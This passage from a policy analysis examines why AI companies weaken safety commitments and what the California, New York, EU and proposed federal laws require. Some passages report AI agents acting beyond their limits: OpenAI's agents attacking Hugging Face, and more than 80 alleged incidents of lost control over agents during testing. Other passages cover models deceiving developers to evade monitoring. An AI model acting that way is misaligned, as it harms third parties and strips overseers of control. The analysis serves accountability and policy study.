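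### Financial pressure without votes

In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita discussed the filing as an experiment in corporate governance. Tallarita has argued that the need for cash undermines such arrangements. Writing about OpenAI in 2023, he predicted that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive".

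Anthropic's share classes let it raise money from new investors without giving them control, but it still needs the money. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Before the offering it had $131 billion on hand, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion of the proceeds. Together, these sums cover less than a third of the commitments, so Anthropic will have to pay for most of the computing power from future revenue or new financing.

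Rijo found that Google could tie $30 billion of that financing to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the published contract. Google has since bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's stock, and $10 billion remained available under the agreement after that purchase. Google's shares carry no votes, but if the trust's directors halted a major model for long enough, Anthropic could miss a target and lose access to funding as well as sales.

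## What makes AI companies give up safety commitments?

Pressure from investors is the most familiar explanation for why AI companies weaken their safety commitments. Scholars and the companies have also blamed employees who own stock, and rivals who would take any business that a careful company turned down. Most large AI companies face all these pressures at once, so it is hard to tell which caused a particular change.

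### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" in 2017 for the tendency of public companies to give up their social commitments over time. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) explains that Hart and Zingales assume only that people care about a harm to the extent that they feel responsible for it, so their argument applies even if shareholders are not selfish.

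Suppose a shareholder owns 1,000 shares, worth $100 each, in a company that avoids polluting. A bidder who plans to pollute offers $110 a share, so she would gain $10,000 by selling. She would give up $50,000 to avoid causing the pollution herself, so she would refuse if the decision were hers alone. But if her shares have only a one in a thousand chance of deciding the outcome, avoiding responsibility is worth only about $50 to her, and she sells. Other shareholders reason the same way, and the bidder wins. Directors who want to keep their jobs anticipate this and start polluting first. Many directors also wrongly believe that the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value, so a company can gradually abandon its commitments even without a bidder.

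The takeover explanation doesn't fit AI companies well. When a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI in February 2025, the company had no large body of small shareholders who could accept, and Sam Altman rejected the offer at once. Anthropic now has public shareholders, but its founders hold 50.1 percent of the general votes, enough to block most hostile bids. If these companies are weakening their safety commitments, the cause must be something other than the threat of takeover.

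### Investors, founders and staff

AI companies raise money often, and each funding round gives investors a chance to ask for changes. If a safety commitment has a 90 percent chance of surviving each round, it has a 35 percent chance of surviving ten. Investors who benefit from its removal have no reason to ask the company to restore it.

Tallarita thinks investors are unlikely to provide money on the scale AI companies need without demanding some control over strategy. OpenAI's record mostly supports him. It renegotiated its profit cap with successive investors, and SoftBank made part of its funding depend on a restructuring. Altman said in May 2025 that raising money would "maybe be easier" if OpenAI were a "fully normal company", according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic's public offering is evidence against Tallarita's view, since its investors accepted almost no say. A company with slowing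 growth might get worse terms, though.

Founders with strong bargaining power can protect a safety commitment from investors, but they can also drop it themselves. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes their motives as mixed. OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit partly to avoid a duty to maximise profit, then added a for-profit business when they concluded they could not compete without more capital.

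The note's main argument is that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people. Start-ups short of cash pay their staff, and sometimes their suppliers, partly in stock. These "superstakeholders" want profits as much as investors do, and they can also cripple the company by leaving. Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft, an investor and supplier, cut off its servers.

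When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, outside investors began pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considered valuing the company's stock at zero. Three months after he returned, a sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Stock worth $1 million at the earlier price was now worth about $2.8 million. The staff who threatened to leave therefore had a strong financial reason to want him back. They may also have trusted Altman, or distrusted a board that had barely explained its decision. The note's account of their motives is admittedly speculative.

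A company could try to change these incentives by giving employees more stock if it met safety targets and less if it had accidents. But such stock usually pays out after about three years, while some dangers could take much longer to appear, and whoever measured safety would control everyone's pay. The note also considers debt, such as bonds that turn into stock if the company abandons its mission. The company could use the proceeds to pay staff in cash, but it would need enough lenders who cared about the mission.

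### Rivals who would take the business

Competition gives AI companies both a commercial reason and a safety reason to drop a safety commitment. A company that delays a model may lose customers to its rivals, and the delay protects the public less if a rival releases a similar model anyway. Outsiders can rarely tell from a company's behaviour which reason mattered more, and companies prefer to talk about safety.

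Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among the leading companies, and for governments to change their incentives, so that safety can keep pace with AI's abilities. These are predictions by businesses with a stake in the answer, and although they may be right, they don't measure how much business a rival would take or how much harm that rival would do.

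### Who can enforce the promise?

Pressure matters less if someone can enforce the company's commitments. In an essay on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Tallarita asks who has the reasons, incentives and power to stop a board from straying from its social purpose. He writes that a detailed contract could forbid particular transactions but could not specify which chief executive to hire or how to balance safety against revenue in unforeseen situations. The board must therefore keep some discretion, which it can use to stray from that purpose. Tallarita wants AI companies to disclose as much as listed companies do and to give outsiders the power and a motive to enforce the mission.

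Anthropic's arrangements show how hard it is to keep safety commitments. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the company's lawyers said that Anthropic and large, long-standing groups of stockholders could sue the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Stockholders might well sue a trustee who cost them money, but are unlikely to sue one for allowing the release of an unsafe model that made a profit.

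Tallarita also considered state attorneys general too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were more active than this view suggests when OpenAI restructured, but no official had a similar role at xAI or DeepMind.

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in March 2023 and turned it into a benefit corporation a month later. Its stated purpose was "to create a material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder reported that Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its progress each year and to publish a report. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, found that xAI quietly amended its charter in May 2024 to end its benefit corporation status.

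That November, xAI joined the lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its mission and told the court it was a Nevada benefit corporation. It did so again in May 2025, a year after giving up that status. Fortune also listed xAI as a public benefit corporation that month. The change became widely known only in August 2025. xAI's lawyers may have made an honest mistake, but it lasted because nobody outside the company had to approve the amendment or even hear about it. Requiring a company to file a document with the state is a very weak altering rule if nobody has a reason to look for the document.

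Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. Tallarita writes that the sale was conditional on an independent "ethics board" overseeing DeepMind's work on AGI. Google never published a list of the board's members. DeepMind's leaders later spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure with more autonomy, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. The Future of Life Institute now describes Google DeepMind as a for-profit company within Google.

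DeepMind's founders had the most leverage before the sale, when they could still refuse it. Afterwards, Google owned the company, and no outsider could insist on the ethics board. Bebchuk's concern about midstream amendments applies especially strongly here because the founders could not vote against the change.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are even easier to change, because the companies that write them also decide when to amend them.

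OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, ruled out releasing any model that posed more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). The limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the "low" and "medium" labels, which OpenAI said had played no practical part in its work. Before OpenAI could release a model with "High" capabilities, it now needed safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reached the "Critical" level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

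The 2025 version also says that OpenAI may lower its requirements for a type of danger if another developer releases a High or Critical model of that type without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI reasoned that a rival's release could raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve.

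These conditions make the clause narrower than a general permission to copy competitors. But one reckless developer could still allow every company with a similar clause to weaken its safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 10 on some scale and a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards of 3, OpenAI could in principle lower its own to 4. OpenAI itself would judge whether doing so increased the overall risk.

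OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. The rewrite was unfinished when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had.

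OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold and suspended many research projects until they could meet a tougher security standard. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. OpenAI told reporters that it was not merely reacting to its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but the attack probably made the delays and overhead easier to justify.

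Anthropic changed its framework more fundamentally. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under the old Responsible Scaling Policy, each level of capability required matching protections, and Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it lacked them. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following [the industry-wide measures] unilaterally" because, if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful companies would lose the ability to do useful safety research.

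Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could compress two years of AI progress into one) in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good. Neither promise therefore applies if even one close competitor can't make that argument.

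OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses on rivals have opposite defaults, though they look similar. OpenAI keeps its limits unless it can prove that a rival has behaved badly. Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it can show that it is well ahead or that its rivals have behaved well. Suppose each company can establish the facts about its rivals only one time in five. In the other four cases, OpenAI's limits stay in place and Anthropic is free to proceed. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to know whether its promises apply, so the default would govern most cases. In April 2026 it added that it might also pause in other circumstances, but it did not commit to doing so.

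Anthropic also strengthened parts of its policy. It must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* records that the trust gained the power in April to request outside reviews of these reports and to approve the reviewers. These are real altering rules, because Anthropic cannot rely heavily on the argument about rivals without the trustees' consent. However, the board only has to consult the trust before amending the policy, so it could repeal the requirement.

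### Erosion or justified revision?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some of them now consider every such promise by an AI company worthless. But a company that never revised its safety rules would also be failing, because tests go out of date and researchers discover new dangers.

A change to a safety commitment is erosion if it lets the company take a risk that the old rule forbade and the company has not provided evidence, which outsiders can check, that the old rule protected people poorly. A change is a justified revision if it adds protection or rests on such evidence. Secrecy and convenient timing are reasons to examine the company's explanation more closely, but they don't prove erosion.

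| Change | Does it allow more risk? | Evidence against the old rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI ends its benefit status (2024) | Slightly, by removing a loose duty and public reports | None published | Erosion, made worse by secrecy |
| DeepMind's independent oversight comes to little | Yes, because Google keeps control | None published | Erosion |
| OpenAI adds its clause on rivals (2025) | Yes, once OpenAI uses it | None yet, though using it requires some | Erosion unless OpenAI proves its case |
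| Anthropic excludes more insiders from a security standard (2025) | Yes | An argument about likely attackers | Unclear |
| Anthropic drops its unconditional pause (2026) | Yes | A prediction about rivals | Erosion |
| Anthropic gives the trust power over outside reviews (2026) | No | Not needed | Justified revision |
| Anthropic lets fewer staff see unredacted reports (2026) | Slightly, because fewer people can object | An argument about leaks | Unclear |
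| OpenAI adds monitoring and security (2026) | No | Not needed | Justified revision |

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that people were more likely to misuse the model by getting around its safeguards than by stealing it, and that few employees would be capable of theft. This argument is about danger rather than the burden of compliance, and it may be correct. But the timing matters. Anthropic began applying the standard eight days later, when it released Claude Opus 4, so the old requirement was about to become a burden.

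Anthropic's decision to drop the unconditional pause is the hardest case. If a pause would only let careless companies take the lead, the old rule protected people poorly, and keeping it would have been a mistake. Anthropic also announced the change and gave its reasons. The decision would have looked much worse if Anthropic had waited until a pause was due.

Still, Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". Its change also went further than its reason required. Much as OpenAI did, it could have kept the pause as the default and allowed an exception when it had evidence that a less careful rival was close behind. That would have preserved the pause in the many cases where nobody knows what rivals are doing. The February change therefore counts as erosion of the commitment, even though Anthropic's overall safety work may have improved since.

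A sound revision can fail the test because outsiders cannot check it. Companies hold most of the evidence about their models and may have good reasons to keep some of it secret. An independent reviewer with access to the evidence would help, so the trust's new power over reviewers is more valuable than it might look.

### What four companies can show

OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepMind all lost or loosened some protection, but they are not a random sample. They are well known partly because they made unusual promises, and a company that quietly kept an ordinary promise would attract little attention. In a random sample of four, the same result would suggest that more than half of all such companies lose or loosen protections, because if only half did, it would happen about 6 percent of the time.

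The four cases are more useful for ruling out simple explanations than for confirming one. Shareholder votes cannot be the whole problem, because OpenAI's staff helped reverse the board's decision without one. Companies can also loosen their rules while they have investors' goodwill, since Anthropic rewrote its policy in the same year that investors accepted stock with almost no control. xAI dropped a public commitment more than a year before most people noticed.

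The cases cannot show how much each pressure contributed, because all four companies needed enormous computing power, competed for the same researchers and faced the same rivals. Isolating the effect of employees' stock would require a similar company that paid only salaries, and no leading AI developer does.

Companies controlled by foundations are common in parts of Europe and offer a larger sample. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reviews research suggesting that these companies resist the profit motive better when the foundation's directors are somewhat separate from the company's managers. That is discouraging for OpenAI, whose two boards largely overlap. But few of the European companies have had to raise money as quickly as an AI developer, so their success may not carry over.

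## Which AI safety protections does the law already make mandatory?

Until recently, an AI company that broke its own safety framework risked bad publicity but usually no penalty. Since January 1, 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York will do the same from January 2027, and the European Union imposes stricter duties. Under the American laws, companies still decide most of what their frameworks commit them to.

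### California's SB 53

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful models. He signed a narrower law, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "very light-touch" because it relies on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable.

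California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier developers", who have trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. The heavier duties fall on large developers, whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. A smaller developer that hides a serious incident also breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under SB 53.

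SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using models inside the company. The law rarely requires a particular approach.

| Duty of a large developer | What SB 53 fixes | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The ten topics, publication, a yearly review and compliance | Where to set danger thresholds, and which tests and safeguards to use |
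| Changes to the framework | Publication of the new text and a justification within 30 days | Whether to change it, and why |
| Report on each new model | Publication by the day of release, with summaries of risk assessments | How to assess the risks, and how much to involve outsiders |
| Risks from internal use | Summaries of any assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services | How often to send them, if it proposes a reasonable alternative to every three months |
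| Critical safety incidents | A report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Whether an event meets the definition, at least at first |
| Public statements | No materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk | How much to say beyond the required documents |

The rule on changes is a lenient altering rule, because the company needs nobody's consent and can publish the new text after the change. On a plain reading, Larkspur could weaken its testing rule on March 1, release a model on March 2 and publish the weaker rule on March 31. The attorney general might answer that Larkspur had to comply with the framework on its website until it posted a new one. Even so, a company can no longer lawfully keep a material change secret for more than a year, as xAI did with its charter.

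SB 53 defines incidents narrowly. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if it injures or kills someone or causes a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

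The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, as far as is known. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed bill, considers this a mistake. The gap is mainly in the law's reporting duty. The attorney general could still seek a penalty if OpenAI's published framework promised controls on internal testing that OpenAI did not apply.

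The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has already alleged such a breach. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's complaint that OpenAI released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. The complaint is only an allegation, and the Midas Project cannot take it to court under SB 53.

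### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026. The Act takes effect nine months after the amendment was signed. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The final Act also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

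In June 2025, the New York State Legislature passed a version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* that went beyond transparency requirements. It prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended text does not contain this ban.

What remains of New York's law is close to SB 53, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, but it is somewhat stricter in the details. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of concluding, or having good reason to believe, that it has happened. They must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in the framework. To send internal risk summaries less often than every three months, a developer needs the agreement of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. In California, it only has to propose a reasonable schedule.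 The New York office can also add reporting requirements by rule, so the state could tighten its requirements without passing a new law.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, whatever its revenue. These companies must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Article 55 adds safety duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the two American state laws. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 calculations would therefore face the EU's safety duties but not those of either state.

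Article 55 requires companies to evaluate these models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. A company that wrote a weak framework and followed it faithfully would comply with the framework rule in California's SB 53, but it would break European law if it left a serious risk unmitigated. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, require the company to restrict or withdraw it.

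Companies have more choice over how to show that they comply. Signatories to the EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice agree to write a safety framework, set their own thresholds for acceptable risk in advance, and send the Commission a report on each model. They must justify their thresholds to a regulator that can object. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act (models with systemic risk) |
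|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Training calculations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | Presumed above 10^25 |
| Revenue threshold for full duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
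| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with the new office policing company filings | European Commission |

Models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to fine model developers only four months ago.

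Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with California's and New York's as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Does punishing broken promises lead companies to promise less?

If a state can punish a company for breaking its own framework, the company's lawyers have a reason to remove promises from it. Suppose Larkspur's framework could commit it either to eight weeks of testing by an independent laboratory before every release or to "seek external input where appropriate". SB 53 appears to permit either wording because both describe Larkspur's approach to outside assessment, but only the eight-week promise is easy to break.

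If Larkspur expected to cut the eight weeks short in one release out of four, the promise would cost it at most $250,000 per release in fines, even if the attorney general caught every breach. Even the smallest company that can face the penalty, with $500 million of annual revenue, takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. If the promise won Larkspur even one large customer, it would be worth keeping. But if no customer cared, Larkspur would lose nothing by deleting it, and would avoid the investigation and headlines that come with a suit. The likely result is boilerplate, which a badly designed penalty default would also produce.

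The EU's much larger fines, which could reach $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion of revenue, should have less of this effect because a company could not escape the duty to mitigate systemic risks by promising less. The Commission might even scrutinize a company more closely if its framework is vague.

The frameworks offer suggestive evidence at best. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" for the California law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. This lets Anthropic make ambitious promises in the voluntary policy without every broken promise being punishable under its duty to follow the legal framework, although the ban on misleading statements still applies. Two months later, it dropped its unconditional promise to pause from the voluntary policy. It later said that it might pause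 in other circumstances, which does not commit it to pausing.

These changes fit the idea that the law discourages firm promises, but Anthropic said it dropped the pause because of competition. It also promised regular risk reports, adding a commitment it could break. OpenAI added its clause on rivals in April 2025, months before California passed SB 53, so companies had other reasons to loosen their frameworks. OpenAI's next framework could provide better evidence. The company was already rewriting the document when the Midas Project complained about missing risk assessments, and it could avoid similar complaints by no longer promising to publish them.

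### Whistleblowers and non-disparagement agreements

Outsiders can seldom tell whether a company has followed its framework, so enforcement depends on employees who can report what they see. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Employees who refused could lose stock they had already earned, and the agreement barred those who signed from disclosing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, left without signing. After the report, Sam Altman apologised and OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested stock. It also released most former employees from the promise.

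OpenAI gave up the agreements because of publicity, so it or another company could have brought them back. SB 53 now prohibits a frontier developer from making or enforcing any contract or policy that prevents a "covered employee" from reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of SB 53. The developer also may not retaliate against an employee for reporting. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The employee can recover legal fees.

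SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with the authority to investigate or fix the problem, but not reports to journalists. If a contract barred all criticism of the company, the company would be unable to enforce that clause against a covered employee's report to the attorney general, but SB 53 would not stop it from enforcing the clause against the same employee's newspaper interview. The law also doesn't mention former employees, who were the people bound by OpenAI's agreements.

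Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are covered. Late amendments narrowed the group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Suppose a tester at Larkspur and an engineer in its advertising team both learn that the company has falsified a safety report. The tester is covered, but the engineer has to rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. If Larkspur had broken no law but was about to release a catastrophically dangerous model, the tester would still be protected and the engineer probably would not.

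Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and update them monthly on any investigation. Developers must share the reports with directors at least quarterly, except with a director accused in the report. These rules may help a board that wants to supervise management, but they don't require the board to act on what it learns.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York depend on the state's general labour law. The EU goes further than either state. Since August 2026, its Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects former workers and contractors, and sometimes people who go to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act. These rights are mandatory in the strict sense because nobody can waive them.

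### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta's November 2026 suit over the Hugging Face attack rests on two older and broader laws. On the first page of the complaint, he cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public-nuisance statute, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Because "unlawful" includes breaches of other statutes, a plaintiff can use the law to enforce those statutes indirectly. A public nuisance is interference with rights that a community shares.

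Neither law requires 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. He wants restitution, the surrender of any resulting profits, $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and court orders to end the alleged practices. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by the OpenAI Foundation and one by OpenAI Group PBC, the penalties would total only $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted violations by the number of people misled, but the court orders would probably matter more than the fines.

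Part of the case depends on OpenAI's public assurances and on Bonta's allegation that it broke its own internal policies, which gives companies another reason to promise less. For the nuisance claim, Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports Bonta's argument that OpenAI's conduct could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. If a court accepts that argument, a company could be liable for dangerous testing even if it had never said anything about safety.

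OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the technical reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. Bonta's office says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says that the state is also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with California law.

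Private groups can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law if they have lost money or property. Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX that same month. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no realistic plan to control their models, and relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. For example, it cites Anthropic's admission in its share registration that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The nonprofits will have to show that they suffered a loss themselves, which may be harder than showing that the technology is dangerous.

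### Bills in Congress

Congress could replace much of this state law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the state may let developers meet its incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard.

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that sought to take AI regulation away from the states (PYMNTS, *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks*, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act little more than a week later. Attempts to override state law then moved to Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were considering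 a deal that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but the states would lose their AI laws.

By early December the leading proposals no longer made this trade. Transformer (December 2026), in "The strongest AI bills yet", describes three of them, none of which had become law by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what they would make mandatory:

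- Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, identifies as H.R. 9925, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

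Schiff's MONITOR Act would change the default most. Under SB 53, a developer may release a model once it has published the required documents, and the state has to act if it objects. Under the MONITOR Act, the model would stay unreleased until the government agreed. Any bill this Congress does not pass lapses in early January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Charters and boards

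SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act regulate what companies do with their models, but none of them restricts charter amendments, sets the board's composition or determines who appoints directors. SB 53 requires developers to describe "internal governance practices", but only those that ensure they carry out their framework. Signatories to the EU's code commit to assigning responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, which can go to a board committee, but the code leaves the choice of directors to the company.

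New York's Act comes closest to addressing corporate governance because it makes large developers disclose their owners, though it gives the state no say over what those owners do. A private company has to name everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more, which for OpenAI would include the OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft. A publicly traded company has to name only those with at least 50 percent. The Act doesn't make clear whether that would include Anthropic's founders, whose majority of the general votes comes from a share with no claim on profits.

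OpenAI faces tighter limits because it accepted conditions from two attorneys general, which bind no other company. Anthropic's founders and employees could overrule its Long-Term Benefit Trust without permission from any AI regulator. Larkspur's shareholders could likewise repeal the release ban in its charter. If its published framework had never mentioned the ban, Larkspur would not have to explain the repeal to California.

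## Which protections should be mandatory, and which can be negotiated?

Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have regulated how companies test and release AI models but have left corporate charters almost untouched. For each protection, a legislature that wanted to go further could make it mandatory, make it a default that companies can change only by meeting a demanding requirement (such as a supermajority vote, a waiting period or a regulator's consent), or leave it to founders and investors.

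### Six criteria

A company is likely to drop a protection from its charter if the harm would fall on people who have no vote, the people who can change the charter would gain, and rivals without the protection could take the company's business. A legislature has the most reason to make a protection mandatory when all three are true. But a mandatory rule will work well only if one version suits every company, outsiders can check compliance, and lawmakers can revise the rule as fast as it goes out of date.

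Competition can give companies a reason to support a mandate. Suppose two developers each earn 10 if both pay for outside testing. If only one stops, it releases its models sooner and earns 13, while the other loses customers and earns 5. If both stop, neither gains customers from the other, but accidents hurt the industry's reputation and each earns 8. Each developer therefore earns more by stopping, whatever the other does. Without a law, both stop and earn 8, but if a law requires both to test, each earns 10. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaders of the largest AI laboratories took a similar position in September 2026, when they said publicly that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. The law helps the two developers only if it also covers any other company that could take their customers.

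A protection should be mandatory if companies have reason to drop it and lawmakers could state it well in a statute. If companies have reason to drop it but need different versions, a default with a demanding altering rule is better, because a company with a sound alternative can get permission to use it. Lawmakers can leave a protection to negotiation if dropping it would mostly harm people who agreed to the deal, or if nobody yet knows whether it works.

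### Ten protections

In the table, "yes" always counts in favour of a mandate. "Default" means a default with a demanding altering rule. The sorting assumes that the law covers only developers of the most powerful models.

| Protection | Would dropping it harm outsiders? | Would those who can drop it gain? | Do rivals make it costly? | Does one rule suit all? | Can outsiders check it? | Is it slow to date? | Treatment |
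|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes | A little | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Mandatory |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mandatory |
| Outside testing | Yes | Yes | Yes | The duty, not the tests | Yes | The duty, not the tests | Mandatory |
| Public notice of changes to safety terms | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mandatory |
| Vote needed to amend safety terms | Yes | Yes | A little | No | Yes | Yes | Default |
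| Mission-first duty on safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Hardly | Yes | Default |
| Independent directors | Indirectly | Often | No | Partly | On paper | Yes | Default |
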